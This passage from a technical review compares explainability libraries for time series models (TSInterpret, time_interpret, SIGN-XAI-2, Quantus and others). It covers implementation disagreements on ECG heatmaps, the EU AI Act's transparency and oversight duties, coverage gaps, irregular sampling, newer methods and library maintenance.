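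The M also consists of large deflections, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies each reading by its average gradient, so large readings tend to score higher. Colouring the tallest peaks without using the network would also mark much of the M. Gumpfer and Hannig co-wrote both the review and the paper that introduced the SIGN method, which is another reason not to treat this picture as showing that SIGN-XAI-2 is better. The review measures disagreement on 443 recordings but shows the M on only one.

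Changing the recording would give better evidence. If smoothing away the second peak in V1 sharply lowered the network's probability of disease, that would show the network depends on the peak. A randomisation test like those in Quantus would also show whether the M stays highlighted when the network's weights are randomised.

### The cost of connecting libraries by hand

Höllig and colleagues argue that the practical obstacles that led them to build TSInterpret also hinder the use of deep learning in safety-critical settings, but they do not measure the effect. Developers had met similar obstacles before TSInterpret, and with other types of data. In *VitrAI*, Hanussek, Kötter and colleagues (2021) describe building a demonstration website for explanations of text, images and tables. The existing frameworks lacked methods, presented results in different ways or did not support current versions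 of TensorFlow, so a developer might have to retrain a working model just to explain it.

Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025), in *UniCoMTE*, extend the counterfactual method COMTE and apply it to a network that detects six heart conditions from ECGs. Each recording has 12 leads with 4,096 readings per lead, or 49,152 values in total. To compare their method with SHAP and LIME, they had to write wrappers, code that converts the data and the network into the form each library expects. LIME has versions for tables, text and images but none designed for ECGs, so they used the one for tables, which treats each reading as a separate column.

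This choice influenced the comparison. UniCoMTE changed an average of 2.93 segments to turn an abnormal result into a normal one, while SHAP returned thousands of scores and LIME returned ten features. Li and colleagues conclude that UniCoMTE's explanations are easier to understand. However, LIME returned ten features because they had set it to do so. If their wrapper had grouped the readings into stretches of signal, as tsCaptum does, LIME would have scored segments too. A comparison of methods can therefore end up comparing wrappers instead, and each new wrapper is another chance to mix up axes, classes or scales. The group has published its code, so others can check for such errors.

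Seven clinicians who specialise in cardiology rated UniCoMTE's explanations 3.69 out of 5 on average. Explanations for right bundle branch block had the highest average, 4.04. The paper gives both 47 and 60 as the number of recordings and thanks one of its own authors among the participating clinicians, so the overall average should be treated with some caution.

Two unhelpful explanations concerned sinus bradycardia, an unusually slow heartbeat. The altered recording, which was supposed to look normal, still had a heart rate of about 50 beats per minute, as slow as the original. Doctors rightly found this medically misleading, but it may still describe the network accurately if the network classifies the altered recording as normal. In that case the explanation has exposed a weakness in the model, and a low rating from doctors would be a poor reason to discard it.

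### What the EU AI Act requires

Peter and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a reason faithful explanations are necessary. Two of its articles on high-risk systems are relevant. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limits and human oversight arrangements and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output.

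Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. In a hospital, this means the doctor must be in a position to reject the system's diagnosis.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* lists medical devices in the second group, so the later date probably applies to an ECG classifier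 sold to hospitals.

Neither article names an explanation method or library, requires a heatmap, or sets a standard for faithfulness. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help people understand an output. A provider might meet the requirements with clear instructions, training and honest figures on where the model fails, so the Act doesn't prove that hospitals need better explanation libraries.

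The quality of the software matters if a provider includes heatmaps. A company could switch from one library to the other in a routine update, which would move the highlighted parts of the ECG without changing the diagnoses. If the two heatmaps differ as much as those in the experiment, at most one is a correct Integrated Gradients explanation, and the doctor has no way to tell which. A wrong heatmap could also make oversight worse than no oversight by giving the doctor a false reason to accept the diagnosis.

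### Would careful reporting be enough?

Four of the five methods gave identical results once their settings matched, which supports the view that scattered libraries are harmless as long as researchers report exactly what they did. Peter and colleagues also found consistent values for ROC-AUC, the one evaluation metric shared by two libraries. They caution that five methods and one metric are too few to show how common disagreements are.

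Sarpong and Commey make a strong case that papers using attributions should report their mathematical assumptions, such as the baseline and the route, because an attribution has meaning only relative to them. They propose a ten-item checklist for such papers. In the ECG test, the baseline and the route were known and were the same for both libraries. The group also reported the number of points and the code underneath each library, but the explanations still disagreed. Reporting the mathematics is therefore not enough when the software causes the disagreement.

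A fuller report would include the version of each library, the complete command with its default settings, which network output was explained, and any normalisation or composite. The version matters because PyPI's page for an earlier release of SIGN-XAI-2 lists Integrated Gradients and mentions custom additions to Zennit, while the current list of methods omits Integrated Gradients. Defaults also differ between libraries, with 50 points in Captum but 20 in Zennit and in PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients*. With these details and the trained network, another group could repeat the ECG test and probably find out in an afternoon why the explanations differ.

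Even complete reporting only makes a result repeatable, and a repeatable result can still be wrong. It also helps only people who already suspect a problem. A team that had used just one of the two libraries would have seen a tidy heatmap with no sign of a problem.

Moving everything into one library would not solve this either. If every team used the same faulty code, all their heatmaps would agree and nobody would notice the error. Comparing separate implementations can expose such errors, as it did here. Peter and colleagues call for a shared, community-run platform and point to Galaxy, which biologists use for reproducible analyses. Such a platform would be most useful if it included common test cases with known answers, like the linear model above. Developers could run these tests automatically before each release, to catch dropped signs or explanations of the wrong output before hospitals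 used the heatmaps.

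## Coverage of time series across the libraries

No single library covers time series completely. A hospital with a PyTorch model for 12-lead ECGs would need TSInterpret for counterfactuals, SIGN-XAI-2 for explanations by frequency, and Quantus or time_interpret to score the results. In the table below, a dash means no known support, and the tasks listed are for time series.

| Library | Data | Tasks | Models | Methods made for time series | Counter-factuals | Frequency | Metrics | Datasets | Last known update |
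|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Any tensor | Any | PyTorch | – | – | – | 2 | – | By mid-2026 |
| tsCaptum | Time series | Classification | PyTorch, scikit-learn, aeon, sktime | – | – | – | – | – | Nov 2024 |
| OmniXAI | Tables, images, text, time series | Anomaly detection, forecasting | Any | Adapted only | Yes | – | – | – | June 2026 |
| PnPXAI | Tables, images, text, time series | Mainly classification | PyTorch | – | – | – | 3 kinds | – | By May 2026 |
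| TSInterpret | Time series | Classification | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn | 6 | Yes | – | – | UCR, UEA | Nov 2025 |
| time_interpret | Time series, text | Classification, regression | PyTorch | 9 | – | – | 17 | 5 | Sept 2025 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | Time series | Classification | PyTorch | 1 | – | Yes | – | – | Dec 2025 |
| Quantus | Images, tables, time series | Classification | PyTorch, TensorFlow | – | – | – | 36 | – | July 2025 |
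| XTSC-Bench | Time series | Classification | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn | 6, from TSInterpret | Yes | – | 11, from Quantus | UCR, UEA, artificial | Oct 2023 |
| xaitimesynth | Time series | Classification | Any | – | – | – | 8 | Generator | March 2026 |
| KnowIt | Time series | Regression, classification, forecasting | PyTorch | – | – | – | – | – | 2025 |
| tslens | Time series | Forecasting | PyTorch | Several | – | – | – | – | Aug 2026 |
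| xeries | Time series | Forecasting | One-step forecasters | – | – | – | – | – | April 2026 |

UEA is the multichannel counterpart of the UCR archive. Neither includes correct explanations.

### From 750 search results to six libraries

Many of the counts in the table come from Peter and colleagues, who searched GitHub on 5 December 2025 with five queries such as "xai time-series" and "explainable-ai evaluation". They narrowed the results in three steps:

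| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| All search results | 750 |
| Duplicates removed | 589 |
| Popularity filter | 115 |
| Manual check | 6 |

The popularity filter removed repositories with fewer than four stars (user bookmarks) and fewer than four forks (users' own copies of the code). In the manual check, the group dropped software that did not claim to support time series, had too few methods and metrics, could not be installed as a Python package, or lacked a publication or adequate instructions. The group also searched the six libraries' dependencies but found no further candidates.

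The six libraries are TSInterpret, tsCaptum, SIGN-XAI-2, Quantus, time_interpret and XTSC-Bench. Together they include 51 explanation methods, 16 of them made for time series, and 52 metrics. Two of the metrics were made for time series, another 44 can run on time series, and the remaining six work only on images. The research literature has other metrics, such as the Attribution Stability Indicator, that none of these libraries includes.

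Nine of the 16 methods are in time_interpret, six in TSInterpret and one in SIGN-XAI-2. None has a second, independent version among the six libraries, so nobody can use these libraries to repeat, for any of the 16, the comparison that exposed the disagreement over Integrated Gradients. The count of 16 also slightly overstates the coverage, because Temporal Saliency Rescaling and Time Forward Tunnel only modify other methods, and RETAIN is a network with built-in attention, so it cannot explain an already trained model.

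### Growth since 2022

Le and colleagues ran a similar search in December 2022 and found that only one of 17 toolkits supported time series. That count is not directly comparable with the newer count of six, because the 2022 search kept only toolkits with at least one metric for evaluating explanations. TSInterpret, tsCaptum and SIGN-XAI-2 have no such metric, so applying the 2022 rule would reduce the newer count to three.

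The same rule left out software that already existed. According to Ecosyste.ms, TSInterpret's repository dates from August 2022, four months before the search, and OmniXAI was also available by then. The number of libraries with both metrics and time series support grew, but probably only from one to three.

Support for time series has improved more clearly among metrics. In 2022, Le and colleagues found no metrics that explicitly supported time series and left that data type out of their detailed comparison.

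### What the 2025 search could miss

The popularity filter removed 474 of 589 repositories, or 80%. It keeps out abandoned student projects, but also new repositories, which start with no stars. XTSC-Bench passed with exactly four stars, although it had not been updated for two years. The search also missed xaitimesynth and tslens, which appeared later, in 2026.

The review's search was unlikely to find forecasting tools. Darts, for example, is presented as a forecasting package, so a search for "xai" or "explanation" can easily miss its SHAP explainer. Omitting these tools is reasonable because the review covers classification, but the review's counts therefore don't describe the whole field.

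The absence of OmniXAI and PnPXAI is harder to understand, since both list time series as supported data, have papers and come as Python packages. The review does not explain either omission, though OmniXAI may have been left out because it documents no classification mode for time series.

Peter and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed software hosted outside GitHub. Their Python requirement also excludes R packages such as innsight. The review contradicts itself about which library contains the artificial datasets of Ismail and colleagues. The text places them in XTSC-Bench, but a table places them in time_interpret. The text is probably right, since XTSC-Bench's developers describe using those designs.

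### Links between channels

Thirteen of the 16 methods accept several channels, but they don't show how the channels interact. Suppose the values $(2, 1, 3)$ come from three ECG leads at one moment, and the model is again $F = x_1 x_3 + x_2$. The attributions $(3, 1, 3)$ don't show that the first and third leads matter only as a pair.

A score for each pair would reveal the interaction. The score is the output with both values present, minus the two outputs with only one present, plus the output with neither. For the first and third leads that gives $7 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 6$, and for the other two pairs it gives 0. But a recording with 12 leads and 1,000 steps has 12,000 readings, which make about 72 million pairs. Scoring pairs of whole leads cuts this to 66 but loses the timing.

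PAX-TS, the forecasting method of Kreuzer and colleagues, measures effects between whole channels in this coarser way. Peter and colleagues suggest combining gradient-based methods, which are fast, with perturbation-based ones, which can test joint effects. For example, gradients could pick out a few dozen stretches of signal for perturbation to test in pairs.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that separate scores for each reading are the wrong kind of explanation for time series. It proposes a standard called DAG-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to represent how the value of one variable influenced another at a later time. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of one-way arrows without loops.) Neither standard attribution methods nor versions adapted to time series can meet it, because a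 table of single scores cannot represent these influences. The scores can still correctly show how much each reading contributed.

### Irregular sampling and missing values

Hospital blood pressure readings often form an irregular time series because staff take them when needed, not at fixed intervals. Spinnato (2026), in *A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification*, describes three forms of irregularity: uneven sampling, missing values, and mismatches in length, alignment or sampling rate. Spinnato calls explanation methods for irregular time series "largely unexplored". *GARLIC* (2026), which presents a model for intensive-care data, warns that ignoring gaps in the data can bias explanations.

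The documented interfaces of the main libraries do little to account for irregularly spaced or missing observations. According to TSInterpret's documentation, a weakness of general methods is that they "do not consider the time component", yet its own explainers receive the number of time steps and not the time between them. Captum and time_interpret also work on plain tables of numbers. OmniXAI accepts timestamps, but its SHAP explainer uses them only as labels. NeuralForecast comes closest to supporting such data, since it gives a separate score to whether each past value was available.

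Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 at 1:00, 1:05 and 1:10, and 80 at 5:00. A heatmap with one cell per reading gives three quarters of its width to the first ten minutes. Uneven spacing also distorts the values that replace masked readings. If DynaMask averages each reading with one neighbour on either side, it replaces the 1:10 reading with 107, because it treats the 5:00 reading as if it came immediately after.

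Spinnato's method, I-BORF, weights each reading by the time since the previous one. The plain average of the four readings is 110, while the weighted average is about 82. The weighting assumes that the pressure was already 80 for most of the gap, but it may not have fallen until 4:55. I-BORF counts recurring patterns in a series and feeds the counts to a simple classifier, so it explains that classifier, not an existing deep network.

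Missing values cause a different error. Programmers often fill the gaps before training, for example with the last known value. Attribution methods don't distinguish these filled-in values from measurements, so a heatmap may highlight a value that was never measured.

Some newer models read a list of events instead of a table, each with a time, a variable and a value. An explanation method can then delete an event without supplying a replacement value, much as it can leave a word out of a sentence. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes deletion as one of three ways to test explanations, though its preferred method is to substitute the patient's nearest measurement of the same variable. Deletion isn't neutral either, because it also hides that a test was ordered, and the model may have learned that doctors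 order certain tests only for very ill patients.

The TI-SAE method learns up to 1,280 recurring patterns from a trained model's internal values. Each pattern involves a few clinical variables and has its own time windows, which the method adjusts to the patient. TI-SAE had the best results in a removal test on four of five model types, and four clinicians gave its patterns average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40. The code is in a separate repository.

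### Ground truth and tasks

In the six libraries, every dataset with known correct explanations is artificial. Several research groups use real, expert-labelled ECGs in which the QRS complex counts as the correct explanation. But like the M shape in the ECG test, these labels mark what a cardiologist would look at, which may not be what the model uses.

The explanation libraries mostly serve classification, whereas Theunissen and colleagues found that all the time series modelling packages they compared emphasise forecasting. As a result, there is little software for explaining a forecasting model, such as one that predicts electricity demand.

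Models that update their output at every step remain awkward to explain, even with time_interpret's two-axis scores. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, one patient's record has at least 1,100 steps, which produces at least 1.21 million scores for each variable and each class. According to the paper, there is no clear method for combining these scores across time.

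### Three newer methods and where their code is

Researchers keep developing methods that address some of these gaps, but the libraries rarely adopt them. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), for example, improves on dividing a series into equal chunks. The method first trains a small network to find short shapes that help separate the classes. It then cuts a new series wherever those shapes occur and computes approximate Shapley values for the pieces. It hides a piece by replacing it with a straight line across the gap.

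On ECGs with QRS labels, ShapeX scored 0.72 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.66 for the next best method and 0.42 for Integrated Gradients. The test suits ShapeX because the method looks for recurring shapes, such as the spike in every heartbeat, whether or not the model relies on them. The ShapeX paper also calls the method's explanations causal, because hiding a piece of the input is an intervention, but this doesn't distinguish ShapeX from ordinary occlusion, which intervenes in the same way.

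Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, give scores to properties of the whole series instead of stretches of it. They split a series into six components:

$$y = \text{trend} + \text{bias} + \text{scale}\times(\text{low frequency} + \text{variance}\times\text{high frequency})$$

Bias is the average level, scale is the largest swing, and variance describes how the size of the fast movements changes over time. To hide a component, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component from a training example and reassembles the series. Six components have only 64 combinations, so computing exact Shapley values is feasible, taking about 6,400 model runs with 100 training examples.

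In one test, a model predicted how long an aircraft engine would last from a pressure reading. KernelSHAP spread its scores across the series, while C-SHAP attributed most of the prediction to the trend. A slow rise spans many readings, so scoring the trend as a whole is an advance on heatmaps. However, the researchers chose the settings by eye and have not tested the explanations on users.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to find concepts by rebuilding each series from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Switching an entry off produces an altered series, and the change in the output of the model being explained shows how much that entry mattered. TimeSAE covers both forecasting and classification. It comes with EliteLJ, a dataset of long jumpers' movements in which experts have labelled the phases of each jump and faults such as a bad take-off.

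TimeSAE had the best average rank in a faithfulness test on five datasets, although another method, CounTS, scored higher on two. Any large change in the output after TimeSAE switches off its own concepts raises the score, so an unrealistic rebuilt series could also raise it.

| | ShapeX | C-SHAP | TimeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | Recurring shapes | Trend, scale, frequency and similar | Learned concepts |
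| Channels | One | One | One or many |
| Tasks | Classification | Classification, regression | Classification, forecasting |
| Extra training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Code | Own repository | No link in the paper | Own library, TimeSAE-Lib |

Peter and colleagues' list of 51 methods does not include ShapeX or C-SHAP, and TimeSAE came out after their search. No other library in the comparison appears to implement any of the three.

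Part of the reason is that most libraries are built for methods that take a model and a series and return scores. ShapeX and TimeSAE must first train a separate network for each dataset, and ShapeX's users must also choose the number and length of the shapes. A library that adopted these methods would also have to manage training runs.

### Dependencies and upkeep

The six libraries have 92 entries in total, counting each method once for every library that offers it. For 66 of these entries, the library runs or reuses code from another project. XTSC-Bench runs TSInterpret, which runs Captum, and Captum needs PyTorch. tslens builds on time_interpret, which extends Captum.

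Reuse saves work, and a correction in Captum can benefit every library built on it, but errors spread the same way. A library that depends on others also needs regular maintenance to keep working, because any of them may rename a command or drop a feature. XTSC-Bench depends on TSInterpret and Quantus, which have both changed since its last update in 2023, so its users may have to install old versions of both.

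Few people develop these libraries. One developer wrote most of TSInterpret and submitted 28 of its 39 pull requests (proposed code changes). Peter and colleagues still gave the library full marks for maintenance, using the scoring rules of Le and colleagues. Those rules give two points for more than three commits on more than three days, two for a commit in the past six months and one for having releases. TSInterpret's latest change was 16 days old on the day of their search. By June 2026, the latest change was seven months old, and the same rules would have given the library three points out of five.

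The history of time_interpret also shows how vulnerable such projects can be when the company hosting them fails. The installation instructions on PyPI's *Time Interpret (tint)* page point to the GitHub account of Babylon Health, a British digital health company that collapsed in 2023. The library survived because Enguehard continued to maintain it under a personal account.

Researchers have little reason to add someone else's method to a library, or to repair it after a PyTorch update, because that work usually can't become a conference paper, while a new method can. ShapeX, TimeSAE and TI-SAE all published separate code, which is the quickest way to let reviewers check a paper.

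Libraries built to explain time series models, such as TSInterpret and time_interpret, also have low visibility. *AION* (2026) describes a software environment that includes 25 packages for time series modelling and analysis. It lists six packages for explanation, including SHAP, LIME and Alibi, and all six are general-purpose. Some of its forecasting packages have their own explanation tools, but the list omits both TSInterpret and time_interpret.

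### One shared library or several

A shared library would let a user run DynaMask, COMTE and DFT-LRP on the same model with the same commands. Its developers could test every method on the same known cases, and researchers would know where to add new methods. The few people who now maintain separate projects could work together. Developers would also be less likely to start a library without knowing of a similar one, as happened with time_interpret.

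The strongest argument against a single library for every model is that explanation methods have different requirements. COMTE needs training data, Time Forward Tunnel works best with models that accept series of any length, and a forecast has many outputs to explain. A library that serves every model tends to choose methods that run on all of them, even if those methods are slow. For example, Dai and colleagues explain that Darts uses permutation SHAP by default because the derivative-based Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP don't work with all its networks and lack the base values its plots need.

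Specialised libraries can also add methods faster. The SIGN-XAI-2 team could add frequency explanations without considering whether they suited forecasters. If a shared library lost its main developer, the maintenance of every method in it would suffer.

Shared conventions would bring many of the benefits with less work. Libraries could all label the time and channel axes, pass along timestamps and a record of which values are real measurements, and return signed scores together with the output they explain. This already works on a small scale. tsCaptum can explain classifiers from scikit-learn, aeon and sktime because the three follow similar conventions, and Quantus can score attributions from any library because it accepts them as plain arrays.

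Conventions need maintenance, but far less than 51 methods do. Peter and colleagues point out that Galaxy, their model for a shared platform, has public funding. For time series explanations, such funding would do the most good if spent on maintenance, since researchers already have good reason to invent new methods.
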